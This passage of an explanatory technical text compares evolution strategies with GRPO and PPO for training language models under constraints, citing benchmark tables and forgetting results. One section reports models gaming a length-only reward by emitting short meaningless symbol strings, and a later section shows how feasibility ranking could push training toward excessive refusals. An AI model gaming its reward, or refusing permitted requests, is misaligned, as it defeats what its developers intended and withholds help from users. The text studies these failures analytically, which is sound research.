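Here N is the number of copies, ε_i is the noise for copy i, σ is the scale of the noise, α is the step size and f_i is a score based on the copy's rank. The update moves the policy in the direction of the noise for copies that rank well. Such methods are called evolution strategies, although they keep one policy between generations instead of a set of parents.

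A gradient method normally can't use an evolutionary ranking, because a ranking has no gradient. Here the software uses each noisy copy of the policy's rank as its score and estimates a gradient by averaging over many copies. It ranks a copy only against others that worked on the same problem, since finishing times on different problems aren't comparable.

The resulting policy kept the delay within the limit 100% of the time on the training problems and 97% on eight test problems. The figures were 60% and 63% for a multiplier method designed for the same task, and 86% and 73% for the rule of serving the job with the earliest due date. But the test problems were slightly altered copies of the training problems. When Hu and colleagues left one training problem out and tested on it, the average delay rose from 29.5 to 54.0, above the limit. On one set of more heavily altered problems, the rule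 of sending the nearest vehicle met the limit 77% of the time, compared with 75% for the trained policy.

The comparison with the multiplier method also changes two things at once, because that method uses both gradients and a penalty weight. It might have struggled even without a constraint, because each run gave only a single score at the end.

Hu and colleagues include a proof that their estimate of the gradient has limited bias. For the proof they replace stochastic ranking with the sum

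P_f·F − (1 − P_f)·φ

where F is the objective and φ a smooth version of the penalty. This is an ordinary fixed penalty with a weight of (1 − P_f)/P_f, or about 1.22 at P_f = 0.45. Measuring delay in seconds instead of minutes would change the balance in this sum but leave stochastic ranking exactly as it was. The proof is therefore about a different method, one that has the problem of units that stochastic ranking avoids.

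The factory method may also lose some of the original benefit of stochastic ranking, which came from letting infeasible candidates become parents. Every copy is discarded after the update, so no infeasible candidate survives to cross a gap between feasible regions. An infeasible copy that ranks well only adds its noise to an average over all 256 copies. With two copies and P_f = 0.45, a feasible copy outranks an infeasible one that has higher reward 55% of the time, which over many updates amounts to a weak preference for the feasible copy.

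### Adding noise to a whole language model

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used an evolution strategy to train language models with up to 8 billion parameters. Most researchers had assumed that random search was impractical with so many parameters, and earlier work had used populations of 10,000 or more on far smaller networks. This method used 30 copies. The update is

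new θ = θ + α·(1/N)·Σ Z_i·ε_i

where Z_i is copy i's reward minus the average of all copies, divided by their standard deviation. Suppose a model has one parameter and three copies with noise of 1, 0 and −1 earn rewards of 3, 2 and 1. Their Z values are 1.22, 0 and −1.22, and the average of Z·ε is 0.82. With α = 0.0005 the parameter rises by about 0.0004.

The evolution strategy scales rewards within a group the same way GRPO does, but its group consists of copies of the model with noise added to their parameters, rather than several answers from one model. Each copy always picks its most probable token, so any difference in reward between copies comes from that noise. The method doesn't compute gradients through the network, which saves a lot of memory.

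The first test was Countdown, in which a model has to reach a target number by combining given numbers. For example, 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 makes 950. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the seven models:

| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO, groups of 30 | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
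| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

The evolution strategy used the same settings for every model. For PPO and GRPO, Qiu and colleagues tried KL weights of 0.001 and 0.005 with two learning rates, and found that progress depended heavily on both settings. For each method, the best combination used the smaller KL weight on five models and the larger one on two, but those two models were different for PPO and GRPO. A KL weight chosen for one method may therefore not suit another, even on the same model and task.

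All of these PPO and GRPO runs had a KL penalty, while the evolution strategy had none. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) compared GRPO without the penalty to an evolution strategy on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a newer model with 4 billion parameters. On Countdown, GRPO reached 74.5%, and the evolution strategy reached 75.1% after 100 updates and 78.6% after 300. The much smaller gap could be due to the model, the missing penalty or better GRPO settings, but it makes the evolution strategy's large advantage in the first study look less general.

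### Short answers and nonsense symbols

The claim that evolution strategies are less prone to reward hacking comes from a second experiment, in which Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to give short answers. The reward depended only on how close an answer's length was to the length of the shortest correct answer. For the prompt "Name one primary color", the shortest correct answer was "Red", so any three characters would have earned the full reward.

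They trained on two prompts and tested on eight, with four runs per setting. The KL divergence is an average per token, and the number after ± is the standard deviation across runs.

| Method | Reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, β = 0 (some runs hacked) | 0.867 | 0.861 ± 0.614 |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 (some runs hacked) | 0.871 | 1.354 ± 0.873 |
| GRPO, β = 0.0167 | 0.911 | 1.591 ± 0.811 |
| GRPO, β = 0.0464 | 0.881 | 1.384 ± 1.187 |
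| Evolution strategy, σ = 0.001 | 0.889 | 0.274 ± 0.096 |
| Evolution strategy, σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 | 0.813 ± 0.212 |

With a KL penalty weight β of 0 or 0.01, models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. Larger weights prevented this. Models trained with the evolution strategy never produced such strings, even without a penalty, and they reached similar rewards with less divergence from the original model.

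The averages leave out the runs with reward hacking, which makes GRPO look better at the two smallest weights than it was. Leaving them out may also explain why the divergence appears to rise as β goes from 0 to 0.0167, when a larger penalty should reduce it. The variation between runs is also large enough to explain the rise.

Four runs without hacking are weak evidence that a method is safe. At any one setting, the true rate of hacking could be as high as 53% and still produce four runs without hacking 5% of the time. The test is also unusual, though demanding, because it uses two training prompts and a reward that ignores meaning.

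Qiu and colleagues suggest that an evolution strategy is less likely to exploit a faulty reward because it looks for a region of good models instead of a single one. A faulty reward helps only if nearby models can exploit it too. In the metal part example, a price list might wrongly show some thicknesses as free. If the search adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 around a thickness of 7, an error covering 6.99 to 7.01 benefits fewer than 2% of the copies, while one covering 6 to 8 benefits about 95%.

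By this reasoning, an evolution strategy protects against narrow errors but only a little against broad ones. A reward model that prefers long answers has a broad error, because many similar models can write at length. The researchers describe their related explanation, that parameter noise smooths a jagged reward, as a hypothesis that still needs direct evidence.

### What happens to the other parameters

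Hoy and colleagues trained their model on Countdown, mathematics, chemistry questions and reading comprehension, first separately and then one after another. In the separate runs, the evolution strategy with 300 updates had the highest accuracy on every task. When they trained on the tasks in sequence, 300 updates per task clearly damaged what the model had learned earlier, so they used 100.

On Countdown prompts alone, the divergence was 0.21 with the evolution strategy and 0.38 with GRPO, which agrees with the results on short answers. The evolution strategy lost this advantage on other tasks. Training on mathematics shifted the model's chemistry answers by 0.62 with the evolution strategy and 0.01 with GRPO. Averaged over three runs, the drift on other tasks was 53% as large as the drift on the trained task with the evolution strategy and 23% as large with GRPO. The 53% figure has a standard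 deviation of 41 percentage points, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

A likely cause is that most parameters hardly affect the reward. The noise in such a parameter has no connection with the scores, but with only 30 copies it doesn't average to zero either. Every update leaves a small random change, and the changes accumulate as a random walk. If d is the number of parameters and T the number of updates, the expected length of the total change is

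α·√(T·d/N)

With α = 0.00075, 30 copies and 4 billion parameters, the formula predicts a total change of 87 after 100 updates and 173 after 400. Hoy and colleagues measured 87.3 and 173.0. The formula doesn't depend on the task, so nearly all of this change was unrelated to what the model learned. GRPO's total changes were 1.0 and 1.8.

Much of this movement does no immediate harm. When the researchers mixed the two trained models' parameters in varying proportions, accuracy never collapsed. But the random changes seem to do harm as they build up. After all four tasks, the evolution strategy had lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 77.5% to 73.8%, while GRPO had raised it to 78.3%. On IFEval, however, which tests how well a model follows instructions, the evolution strategy gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3.

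Forgetting was stronger in a single run with Llama-3.2-3B. With the evolution strategy, Countdown accuracy fell from 37.4% just after training on that task to 20.3% after training on the other three tasks. With GRPO, it rose from 37.8% to 40.3%. According to Hoy and colleagues, a 2026 study by Abdi and colleagues also found much more forgetting with evolution strategies than with GRPO, on two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

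KL divergence didn't reliably predict these losses. In the Llama run, the final divergence on chemistry questions was 2.33 with GRPO and 1.36 with the evolution strategy, yet GRPO's accuracy on them was slightly higher. So low divergence on one task, as in the experiment with short answers, is poor evidence that a model has kept its other abilities. All four tasks had checkable answers, so the 2026 comparison doesn't show whether evolution strategies resist reward hacking.

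One possible remedy is to add a KL penalty to the evolution strategy, reducing each copy's reward by β times its estimated divergence. This would avoid the gradient errors that affect GRPO. But the copies would have to sample their tokens, because K1 and K3 are generally biased if a copy always picks the most probable token. The prompts used for the penalty would also have to cover the abilities the developer wants to protect.

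### Ranking answers by feasibility

The answers that GRPO samples for one prompt look like a small population, and in principle one could rank them by Deb's rules, with every feasible answer ahead of every infeasible one. GRPO could then use the ranks in place of rewards, much as the factory method does with its copies. Take four answers to a request, with scores for helpfulness and for breaking a safety rule:

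| Answer | Helpfulness | Violation | Rank | Score after GRPO's scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 3 | −0.45 |
| B | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 1.34 |
| C | 0.3 | 0 | 2 | 0.45 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.5 | 4 | −1.34 |

Training would make B and C more probable and A and D less probable. A fixed penalty would need a weight above 3 to produce the same order in this group, and another group might need a different weight. The ranking needs no weight, but it needs a rule for ties, because if all the answers are equally good, arbitrary ranks would push the policy in random directions.

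The feasibility rules have a different effect here than in a population of designs, because training is searching for a policy rather than a single answer. In the earlier two-action example, the best feasible policy chooses the costly action A 40% of the time and B otherwise. If training ranks single actions against the budget, B always ranks above A, and the policy learns never to choose A. Ranking answers by feasibility therefore suits a constraint that every answer must satisfy, but is too strict for a budget on the average cost.

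It could also favor refusals. Suppose a model refuses a certain kind of request 5% of the time, gives a safe and helpful answer 1% of the time, and gives an unsafe answer otherwise. A group of eight responses has about an 8% chance of including at least one safe and helpful answer, and a 31% chance of including a refusal but no safe and helpful answer. A refusal would rank first about four times as often as a safe and helpful answer. Training would make refusals more common before the model had produced many better answers, much as copies of the first feasible beam filled Deb's population.

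Misjudging feasibility also matters more under these rules than under a moderate penalty. If a learned cost model, such as Dai and colleagues', labels an unsafe answer as safe, that answer would outrank every answer the model labels as unsafe, however small their estimated violations.

These objections are weaker when a program can check the constraint exactly, such as whether code compiles or an answer has the right format. Under the ByteDance system's length penalty, every correct answer within the length limit already ranked above every wrong one. This is a similar ordering, with correctness in place of feasibility.

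An evolution strategy would avoid the difficulty with average budgets, because its candidates are whole models. It could estimate each copy's average cost over many prompts and rank the copies by feasibility. A copy that chose action A 40% of the time would count as feasible. But the estimates would have to be precise. If the limit on harmful answers is 2% and the software tests each copy on 200 prompts, the estimated rate is typically off by about one percentage point. The ranking would then often fail to distinguish a copy with a true rate of 1.5% from one at 2.5%, and copies that differ only by a little added noise may have even closer rates.
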